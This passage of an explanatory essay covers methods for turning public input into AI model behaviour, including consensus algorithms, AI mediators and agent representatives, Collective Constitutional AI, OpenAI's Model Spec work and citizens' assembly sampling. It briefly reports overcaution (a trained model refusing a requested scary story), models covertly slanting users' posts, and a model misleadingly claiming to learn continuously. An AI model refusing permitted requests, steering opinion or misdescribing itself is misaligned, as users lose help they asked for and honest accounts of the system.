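1 − t + ε

of everything the model might write. Here ε is a margin of error. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

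If the 50 Muslim participants (out of 1,000) who objected to suggesting a pastor all preferred more than 95% of the alternatives to that statement, they could block it (with ε at zero), without software having to identify them as a group. They couldn't block a statement they merely found mediocre. A larger minority would have a stronger veto, which isn't the case under group-aware consensus.

To find such a statement, the researchers' algorithm draws a random sample of statements from the model. It then picks a voter at random, removes that voter's least favourite statement, and repeats until one is left. The number of statements needed depends on the margin of error, not on the size of the population. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula requires almost 11,000 statements. Nobody could read that many, so a model would probably have to predict people's votes here too.

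Much smaller samples were enough in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters and write 100 statements on each topic, then gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They measured the smallest ε at which no coalition could block the winner, so a lower score is better. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.001, the Schulze method 0.011 and a random choice 0.061. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes scored worst, at 0.087. The Schulze method's weakness therefore added only about 0.01 to its average score, although real voters may be more divided than simulated ones.

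The veto's usefulness also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If almost all of them ignore religion, a devout minority can block the worst ones but will still have a poor selection. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would have to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

### A list of statements

In generative social choice, a framework from Fish and colleagues, a model writes a short list of statements that represents the participants in proportion to their numbers, so no single statement has to suit everybody. To choose ten statements for 1,000 people, one method looks for the statement that best suits some group of 100, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. As in the Habermas Machine, a model can predict how much each person would like each statement.

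The idea is close to justified representation, but the model can write a statement that no participant thought of. If the 100 devout participants in the girl's case agree, one of the ten statements should suit them. As Chooi and colleagues point out, such a list can be fair to minorities without containing any common ground. One statement might be that the chatbot should ask about the girl's faith, and another that it should avoid the subject. A developer would get a good picture of public opinion from the list, but someone would still have to choose between the two statements.

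### Whether the model's leanings enter the text

Even light editing can change the opinion in a text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked language models to improve people's social media posts on subjects such as abortion and feminism while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to push posts on a given topic in one direction. That direction correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' stated opinions. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a favourable opinion but shifted posts against it. A convener therefore can't check a mediator for bias just by asking for its opinion on the topic.

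The company that runs the model can also introduce bias. X has a feature in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, and they traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model.

Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the Habermas Machine by running an online assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Participants also became more favourable to a higher minimum wage, net-zero emissions and encouraging national pride. Four of these five changes were towards the political left, which might be the result of a left-leaning model or of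 good discussion.

To separate these explanations, the researchers tested whether groups moved further when their statements leaned more to one side than their members did. They found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against bias, but the test relies on differences in how far the statements leaned, so it would have had little chance of detecting a slant that the machine applied equally to every group's statements.

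Chooi and colleagues found a clearer problem when a model has to guess what people want. They asked a GPT model for a common-ground statement on abortion and told it only the topic. Its statements scored 0.010 on their measure with a mixed population of simulated voters, but 0.278 with conservative voters, a score that means a large coalition could easily have blocked them. The model did better when given descriptions of the voters, but still much worse than the veto-based rule. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 real opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

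Using models from several companies may help less than it seems. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and found that they agreed with each other 92% of the time on average, compared with 89% for politicians in the same party.

### AI facilitators

A facilitator can influence a group's conclusion without writing it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a real donation budget among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of two studies, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a model that summarized the discussion, and one with a model that monitored it for problems such as premature agreement.

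The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them, most often because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that a facilitator is neutral.

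These results don't contradict the British trials, because the Habermas Machine gave people a text to criticize and more time to think. The charity groups also had an incentive to agree even without help, since more agreement gave them more influence over the donations.

In some designs, the model helps participants before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants changed their rating of a policy after reflecting on it with an AI, compared with 17.4% of a control group. The researchers say these changes could result from either constructive reflection or steering by the AI.

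### AI representatives

People have time for only a few deliberations, however good the mediator is. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. The person delegates judgment to the agent, which has to decide how to respond to arguments the person has never heard.

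Anthis and colleagues began with 1,000 deliberations in which agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real people would surely have disagreed more. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar problem in its title. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

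They ran 5,947 of these deliberations with simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |preferred share − final share|

If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group splits it equally, the differences add up to 40 points and the similarity is 80.

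Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, though exaggerated preferences helped less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. Using logical arguments rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

These results are worrying for a method meant to represent people equally. Someone could gain influence without a better argument by paying for a better model or telling their agent not to compromise. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how much each agent can say, but haven't tested this. A convener could also require every agent to use the same model and instructions, but any bias in that model would then affect everyone's representative. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026)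 found that groups of agents can settle on a biased consensus, and that mixing different agents reduces this.

In the main study, 746 Americans each tried three processes in random order. In direct discussion, the participant was the only human and debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the second process, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in her place. In the third, the baseline, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget itself, taking the other views from four mock interviews.

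Participants preferred to take part themselves, rating direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The table shows how far direct discussion and representation by an agent each exceeded the single AI, in standardized units, and how much of direct discussion's advantage the agents recovered.

| Measure | Agent's advantage | Direct discussion's advantage | Share recovered |
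|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasize the 68% for satisfaction and the 82% for fairness. The fairness result is strong, because participants' ratings of the agents and of direct discussion didn't differ significantly. The satisfaction result depends more on the measure, and the agents recovered less by the other two. All the shares also use a low baseline, and none of them measures how agents compare with a discussion among humans. Participants split evenly when asked about that comparison, but they hadn't tried a discussion among humans in the study.

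Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. More accurate agents might therefore not close the gap. Some people may want to speak for themselves, and one participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Some participants who took part directly found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

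People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion, than people with more cooperative agents did. If users can instruct their own agents, many will probably tell them to be stubborn, and the simulations suggest that stubborn agents would also gain influence. Deliberation among such agents might resemble a negotiation between lawyers more than an exchange of reasons.

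Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after an agent represented them. The small difference suggests that people can learn from a debate they didn't join. But the study had no control group that answered twice without either kind of deliberation, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency.

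### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for users who may not know that a deliberation is taking place. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It then joins new deliberations on a schedule, writes an opinion from that memory, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds its own. The site uses the Schulze method to select the winning statement. It had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents when Low, Duys and colleagues reported on it in *HABERMOLT* (2026).

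Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. The obvious explanation is that agents fall back on the model's own views when they don't know the user's. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but agents with longer memories also didn't write more distinctive opinions.

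The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, using language models to judge the results. Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored about 3 or 4, but its statements represented the agents less well.

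Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes in future, so a user who finds a mistake has to find and fix each earlier opinion separately. For example, if an agent had wrongly reported in several deliberations that a devout user wanted chatbots to keep religion out of conversations about abortion, each of those opinions would count until she corrected it.

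## From public judgments to a trained model

Before a developer can train a model on votes or a consensus statement, someone has to convert them into a form that training software can use. This involves many small decisions, and participants usually make none of them. The best-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. As far as Huang and colleagues know, it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public.

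### Collective Constitutional AI

Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on rules for an AI chatbot, and could propose their own rules after casting 30 votes. In total, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The table shows the decisions the project's staff made in turning these statements into a model.

| Stage | Result | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 American adults | To admit only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it |
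| Opening statements | 21 statements | Which examples to show first, including seven based on Anthropic's own principles |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Which submissions were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or unclear |
| Selection | 95 ideas | Which score to use and where to put the cut-off |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Which statements meant the same thing, and how to phrase them as instructions |
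| Training | One model | Which practice prompts to use, and how much each principle counts |

Some of these decisions were hard to avoid. Pilots without the screening questions drew more spam, and without opening statements, participants were often confused about what to propose. Moderators also tried to rewrite unclear statements instead of deleting them. But they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't report anything. Whether an AI should report its users is still a moral question, and it matters more now that many AI systems can send messages on their own.

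The cut-off had a larger effect. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers wanted the public's version to be about as long, partly because their training software had already worked with a text like that. So they took statements in order of group-aware consensus, highest first, until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at about 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). In the earlier example, 70% of each group, secular and devout, wanted the chatbot to help the Christian girl find someone who had faced the same decision, so that statement would have scored 0.49 and been left out.

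Such a high bar for consensus also removes the questions that people most need decided. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached consensus, so the final list doesn't settle which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and say that choosing those trade-offs will need much more human input.

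Bridging may have made little difference to the list, because most votes were lopsided. The median statement had a gap of 75 percentage points between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. When agreement is that high, a simple vote count will probably select many of the same statements. Anyone could check this using the data the researchers published.

Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus, so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several participants had typed it. Repetition matters because, in this kind of constitutional training, a language model judges each pair of answers by one principle drawn at random. With duplicates removed, every principle on the public's list was equally likely to be drawn. An instruction to choose the "more convenient" response therefore had as much weight as one to choose the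 response that most respects human autonomy. Participants probably wouldn't have wanted that, but nobody asked them how important each principle was. Huang and colleagues mention that a developer could instead draw principles in proportion to their consensus scores.

Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the response that is "most respectful". This turns a minimum standard into something to maximize. For example, one instruction was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the trained model declined, although the people who supported this principle presumably didn't want to ban horror stories. A model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote the story.

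The wording can also hide a disagreement. Another principle favours the response that is "least likely to injure a human being". Two participants could vote for this principle but disagree about whether a fetus is a human being. If the girl asks about abortion, the model applying the principle has to take a side or avoid the question.

### How the public's model behaved

To test the constitution's effect, the researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the practice prompts and the human ratings used to train both models to be helpful. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the public influenced only part of the training.

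The two models did almost equally well on tests of capability. The public's model scored 72.3% on general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while Anthropic's scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters who talked to both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 points on an Elo scale, which means they would prefer it about 53% of the time. This difference was barely significant, and the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning.

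The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't include enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, religion and age, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. That fits the public's request for a chatbot that is understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, a request with no close match in Anthropic's list.

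This doesn't show that public input reduces bias in general, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same principle themselves. But they hadn't, and Anthropic seems to have kept the public's suggestion. Anthropic said in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that this research had led it to add a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution.

More surprisingly, the public's model matched the opinion-poll answers of every American political group less closely than Anthropic's model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as the public's principles on impartiality would suggest. If they are right, people wanted a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions, so a developer can't test whether a model follows the public's wishes by checking whether it agrees with the public.

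The public's model more readily answered contentious questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model said it had no view. It also said that dogfighting should be banned, where the other declined to give advice. However, it claimed to learn continuously and become smarter with more data. This claim was misleading, because a deployed model of this kind doesn't learn from its conversations, but it fits a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples can't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

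Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model follows its constitution. They relied on standard tests and selected examples, which show that the models differ in ways that mostly fit their constitutions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the result a success but was more excited about the process than the model. It hoped that communities would use similar methods to train models for their own needs.

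### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's 2025 study started from an existing document, the Model Spec, which participants didn't have to read. About 1,000 people each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They also scored or wrote criteria for a good answer.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the document and ranks the same four answers. Its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

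It's hard to tell how impressive 80% agreement is. If the figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50%. The ranker had also learned from human preference data in earlier training, which OpenAI says probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. A model that predicts people's general preferences well might agree with participants almost as often without the Spec. Running the ranker without the Spec would have shown how much of the agreement was due to the text.

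OpenAI derived its proposals from the disagreements in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree with participants more often. In the other version, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, for example that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version could handle more explanations than one researcher, who couldn't read those of a million people. But it selects wording that works for one ranker, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results may change with a different model.

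Staff adopted some of the proposals and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified the text, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of its hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

The reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't see. Someone who reads one persuasive political message may find it harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if a campaign generates a million of them. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt every proposal automatically. But nobody told participants about this risk, so their answers don't show that they would have disagreed with the reviewers. A deliberative poll could have included it in the briefing.

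OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals. It concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that it could only be sure by asking them about each change and its effects on the model. A second survey would have been a fairly cheap way to check this in a study of this size.

### Different readings of the same principles

Both companies relied on a language model to apply a written text, and two models can apply the same text differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers started with three datasets in which people or AI judges had chosen between two chatbot answers. They used language models to infer principles that might explain the choices, then compiled lists of up to 30 principles each. Finally, they tested whether those principles could predict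 choices the models hadn't been shown.

In one method, a language model read the whole list of principles and picked an answer. In another, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer with more principles in its favour won. The two methods used the same principles but chose the same answer only 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues cite this figure. It concerns how to combine principles, a question Huang and colleagues left to the model.

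When two different models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed about which answer it favoured roughly 73% of the time. When the researchers reran a single model, its two runs agreed only 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models may be inconsistency that a developer could reduce by averaging several runs. The remaining gap of about eight percentage points is evidence that the models interpret some principles differently.

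These numbers may not carry over to a company's constitution. The principles came from models' guesses about why people had chosen certain answers, and several of the six models were small or old by current standards. A longer document that explains its reasons might also leave less room for interpretation. But the public's 75 principles are more like the lists in this experiment than like such a document. Some of them, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", leave nearly all the interpretation to the model that applies them.

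Better wording helps somewhat. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and rewrote borderline ones, using examples where those principles had succeeded or failed. Agreement between the two methods rose from 73% to 78%, but agreement between different models hardly changed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related remedy from law, rewriting a rule until interpreters with different perspectives read it the same way. It also proposes limiting how a model may interpret the rule, much as courts follow conventions for reading statutes. It measures disagreement by entropy, as the Meaning Alignment Institute did when deciding whether to keep an arrow in a moral graph.

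A developer who wants to find ambiguous principles should test them on cases. Dong and colleagues tried their measure on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. Judging how each policy applied to particular cases revealed which policies caused disagreement, while asking a language model to rate ambiguity directly did not. In a public process, participants could help with this testing by reading the answers a model picks under their principles and saying whether those match what they had in mind. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and having them judge particular cases.

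### Moral graphs and bridging ratings as training signals

A moral graph could reduce the ambiguity about which principle applies. In constitutional training, a developer could replace the random draw with four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's message and identifies the context, such as advising someone in distress.
2. Software looks up the highest-ranked value for that context in the graph.
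3. The model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits the policies on that values card.
4. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, and then the chatbot.

For the girl's question, the comparison might depend on whether an answer helps her work out why she feels torn. Convenience would matter only if participants had ranked a value like that highest for this context. But a model still has to recognize the context, and staff have to decide what to do when two contexts apply and their highest-ranked values conflict, as they might if the girl is in distress and also needs medical facts quickly.

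No one seems to have trained a model in this way on values from the public. The Meaning Alignment Institute trained its own model on machine-written values. A good test would be to train three copies of the same model, one on the graph, one on the participants' unrefined first answers, and one on a company's constitution. Participants could then compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether refinement improves a model's behaviour, which neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI tested.

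Bridging ratings could go into training more directly, because they are already numbers. In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI systems write Community Notes and human raters still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the ratings to improve the AI writers through "reinforcement learning from community feedback." A developer would train a model to predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a note, then reward the AI writer for notes it predicts will appeal to all of them.

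This approach differs from ordinary RLHF in how the developer combines the ratings. In the earlier example, a reward based on average approval would push the model towards leaving religion out of its answer to the girl, while one based on group-aware consensus would push it towards helping her find someone who had faced the same decision. The developer can use the same votes for both, but group-aware consensus requires a different formula and a way to identify the groups.

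Maximizing either reward has similar dangers. The writer is trained to score well with a model of the raters, so it may learn to produce replies that sound balanced to everyone but have little content, or that are persuasive but wrong. On Community Notes, human raters catch some of these failures before a note appears, but a chatbot's reply goes straight to the girl, with no panel of raters from both sides to check it first. On very divisive questions, every possible reply may get a low score, and the writer would then learn mostly from small errors in the predicted ratings.

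### What the companies do now

Developers in several countries now publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Microsoft published its own in September 2026. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), developers have little independent guidance on how to write these documents. Their staff write them, and the public has had a small part in the two best-known ones.

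Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it has not described any vote or deliberation by the public. The 2023 project may have influenced the text indirectly, through the principle on disability rights or what staff learned from the project.

OpenAI reports more public influence. It said in March 2026 that it had made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and efforts to collect democratic input. In the same account, OpenAI said that the Spec usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do. A change that staff adopt may therefore take time to reach a model, and training can still fail to produce the intended behaviour in unusual situations.

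In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the five values through a public process. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the model within them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Comments on a finished text could change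 the next version, but they give people less influence than a say in the draft would.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict. The Model Spec includes examples to show how a model should handle such conflicts, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Participants in a public process could supply harder examples from the cases they disagree on, which are where a model most needs them.

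One new passage deals with refinement in a single conversation. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points with her. However, it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In the girl's case, the model would help her think the decision through without steering her towards the answer it expects her to reach. Participants in the moral graph trial asked for much the same thing, so a developer's staff can sometimes arrive at the public's view without consulting it, though they can't know they have done so until someone asks the public.

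## Sample size, representativeness and cost

Public input comes from a small sample of people, and most of those invited decline. Conveners must therefore decide how to find participants, how many they need and how much to spend on each. On a fixed budget, a larger sample gives more precise percentages but leaves each person less time to learn and talk.

### Selection by lot

Organizers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members in two stages. They first invite people at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 according to DemNext's practitioner guide *Before the Assembly*. Typically 2% to 5% accept. Software then draws a panel from these volunteers to meet quotas, such as 19 to 21 women among 40 members.

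Organizers set the quotas because some groups volunteer more than others. Graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than people without degrees. In Lisbon, where organizers set no quotas, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education. Most of the 2,004 people who registered for a Swiss assembly in 2025 were men, but the University of Zurich reports that the second draw corrected the imbalance.

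However, quotas conflict with the idea that everyone in a lottery should have the same chance. Suppose half the public have degrees, but 80 of 100 volunteers do. A panel of 20 with ten graduates gives each graduate a 12.5% chance of a seat and each other volunteer a 50% chance. This inequality is unavoidable and easy to see when there is only one quota. If there are quotas for age, sex, education and region at once, the chances also depend on how the software searches for a panel that meets them all.

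*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that a widely used older program almost never selected some volunteers. The program added members one at a time and avoided anyone likely to break a quota later, so people with several over-represented characteristics had very little chance. In one pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places. The average chance of selection was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer's was no more than 0.03%.

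Flanigan and colleagues' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, designs the lottery before drawing anyone. They define the fairest lottery as the one that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN builds a collection of panels that each meet every quota and calculates how likely each panel should be to make the lottery as fair as possible. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, until no new panel would help. In the pool of 1,727, everyone's chance rose to at least 2.6%. Across ten real pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the average chance.

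Organizers can also let people check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers listed 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the chosen panel's number in public. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

LEXIMIN equalizes the chances of selection only among volunteers. People who don't accept the invitation have no chance of a seat, and at usual acceptance rates that means nearly everyone invited.

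### Who accepts an invitation

The best evidence on how volunteers differ from everyone else comes from an Austrian assembly of 50 people, which the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up in 2024 to discuss wealth inequality and give away €25 million of her money. The organizers invited 10,000 residents, paid members €1,200 per weekend, and provided childcare and interpreters. About 1,400 registered, a very high rate, and the LEXIMIN algorithm produced a panel that closely matched the population in 35 categories.

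In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared people who volunteered for an assembly but weren't selected with 1,002 Austrian residents who answered a survey. On a scale where 1 means supporting taxes on both wealth and inheritance and 0 means opposing both, the volunteers averaged 0.93 and the residents 0.76. The volunteers were also more politically active. Both differences shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for people's backgrounds. Only 305 of the unselected volunteers agreed to join the study, and they may have been keener than the others, so the true gap could be smaller still. The assembly was called by an heiress who campaigns against inequality, so it may also have attracted supporters of redistribution more than most assemblies would.

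The pattern also appears outside Austria. Talukder and Paulis found in *Reconsidering Diversity* that participants in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland were more interested in politics than the general public was, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also had distinct views on the topics under discussion. A panel can therefore match the population in age, sex and education and still have unusual opinions.

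Quotas don't always get even the demographics right. In a German climate assembly of 160 people, 18% had only the lowest school qualification, compared with 29.6% of the population, according to *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* The organizers of France's convention on end-of-life care noticed that the draw had missed the very poorest people, who often had no phone. They asked a charity to recruit six more members, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. DemNext advises against this because such members may feel they are there only to represent a group. That is a fair concern, but having nobody in severe poverty at a convention on dying seems worse.

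Some organizers now also set quotas for opinions. The panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) matched the public on political views and concern about climate change. This is probably the most direct remedy for the Austrian problem. However, volunteers could misstate their views to improve their chances of selection, and each added quota makes those chances less equal. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) also points out that organizers have to name the relevant characteristics before the draw. Any characteristic they don't think of therefore gets no quota.

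According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, most citizens' assemblies, including those in Ireland and France, don't record members' attitudes at the start. Many organizers therefore wouldn't know whether those attitudes were unrepresentative of the public's. A deliberative poll records attitudes in its first survey.

If a developer invited people to spend three weekends discussing how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion, people firmly on either side would probably accept more often than people with mixed feelings. The panel might have the right number of Democrats, Republicans and churchgoers but still lack people who find the question as hard as she does.

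A panel can also become less representative after it is drawn. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that months often pass before a panel meets, and some members drop out during that time. It proposes choosing alternates who would best fill the likely gaps. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead aims for a panel that stays representative after losing members. Snohomish County's assembly shrank from 40 people to 29, so dropout can matter as much as the original draw.

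### What a sample can estimate

If a random sample of n people answers a yes-or-no question, and a share p says yes, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of such samples give a result within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split. A random sample of n people has a 0.99ⁿ chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The table applies both formulas to four of the processes described earlier.

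| Process | Participants | Margin for a 50% answer | Chance of missing a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County assembly | 40 | 15.5 points | 67% |
| National sample in the poll on Colorado's AI law | 202 | 6.9 points | 13% |
| Moral graph trial | 500 | 4.4 points | 0.7% |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | 3.1 points | Under 0.01% |

Population size hardly affects how precise a survey's estimates are unless the sample is a large part of the population. A sample of forty people would give about as poor an estimate of opinion in a county as in a whole country.

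These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone invited takes part. Adding people reduces random error but not self-selection bias. Suppose 50% of the public want a chatbot to mention religion to the girl, but 60% of people who tend to volunteer do. A sample of 40 volunteers would probably give a figure near 60%, with a margin of error wide enough to include the true 50%. A sample of 1,002 would also give about 60%, but with a margin of three points, so the result would look precise but be wrong. Quotas reduce this ten-point bias only if they cover characteristics that correlate with the opinion in question.

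The formula also assumes that people answer independently, and discussion makes members of the same group more alike. If each group has m members, the sample carries as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent people. Here ρ measures how similar answers are within groups. It is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if every group is unanimous. With 202 people in groups of ten and a ρ of just 0.05, the sample is worth about 139 people, and the margin grows from 6.9 to 8.3 points. With a ρ of 0.3, it is worth about 55 people and the margin is 13 points. Ordinary polls don't have this problem, because respondents never meet.

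A whole assembly can also converge on one view. After the Austrian assembly, 87% of the members who answered the survey favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first million euros. This option was on the assembly's website from the start, and members discussed it repeatedly. Perhaps it was the best option, but agreement among 39 people who heard the same case for it is much weaker evidence of that than agreement among 39 who reached the view separately.

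### Perspectives and percentages

A small jury can still be useful. Involve, a British charity that runs citizens' juries, says in *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* that juries of 12 to 30 people do not "get close to being representative" but can still include a wide range of perspectives. If 10% of the public hold some view, a random group of 18 will include at least one person who holds it 85% of the time. For a view that 20% hold, the figure is 98%. But a group of 18 would give a very poor estimate of how common either view is.

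A jury needs at least one person with a given perspective so that the others can respond to it. For the girl's question, one juror who had faced the same decision could describe what she had needed to hear, and the others could use this whether women like her made up 2% or 20% of the public. A survey is better for measuring how common a perspective is. A lone juror still has to speak up and be taken seriously, which is a lot to ask of the one Muslim in a group of 18. Views held by 1% of the public will usually be missing from a group that size.

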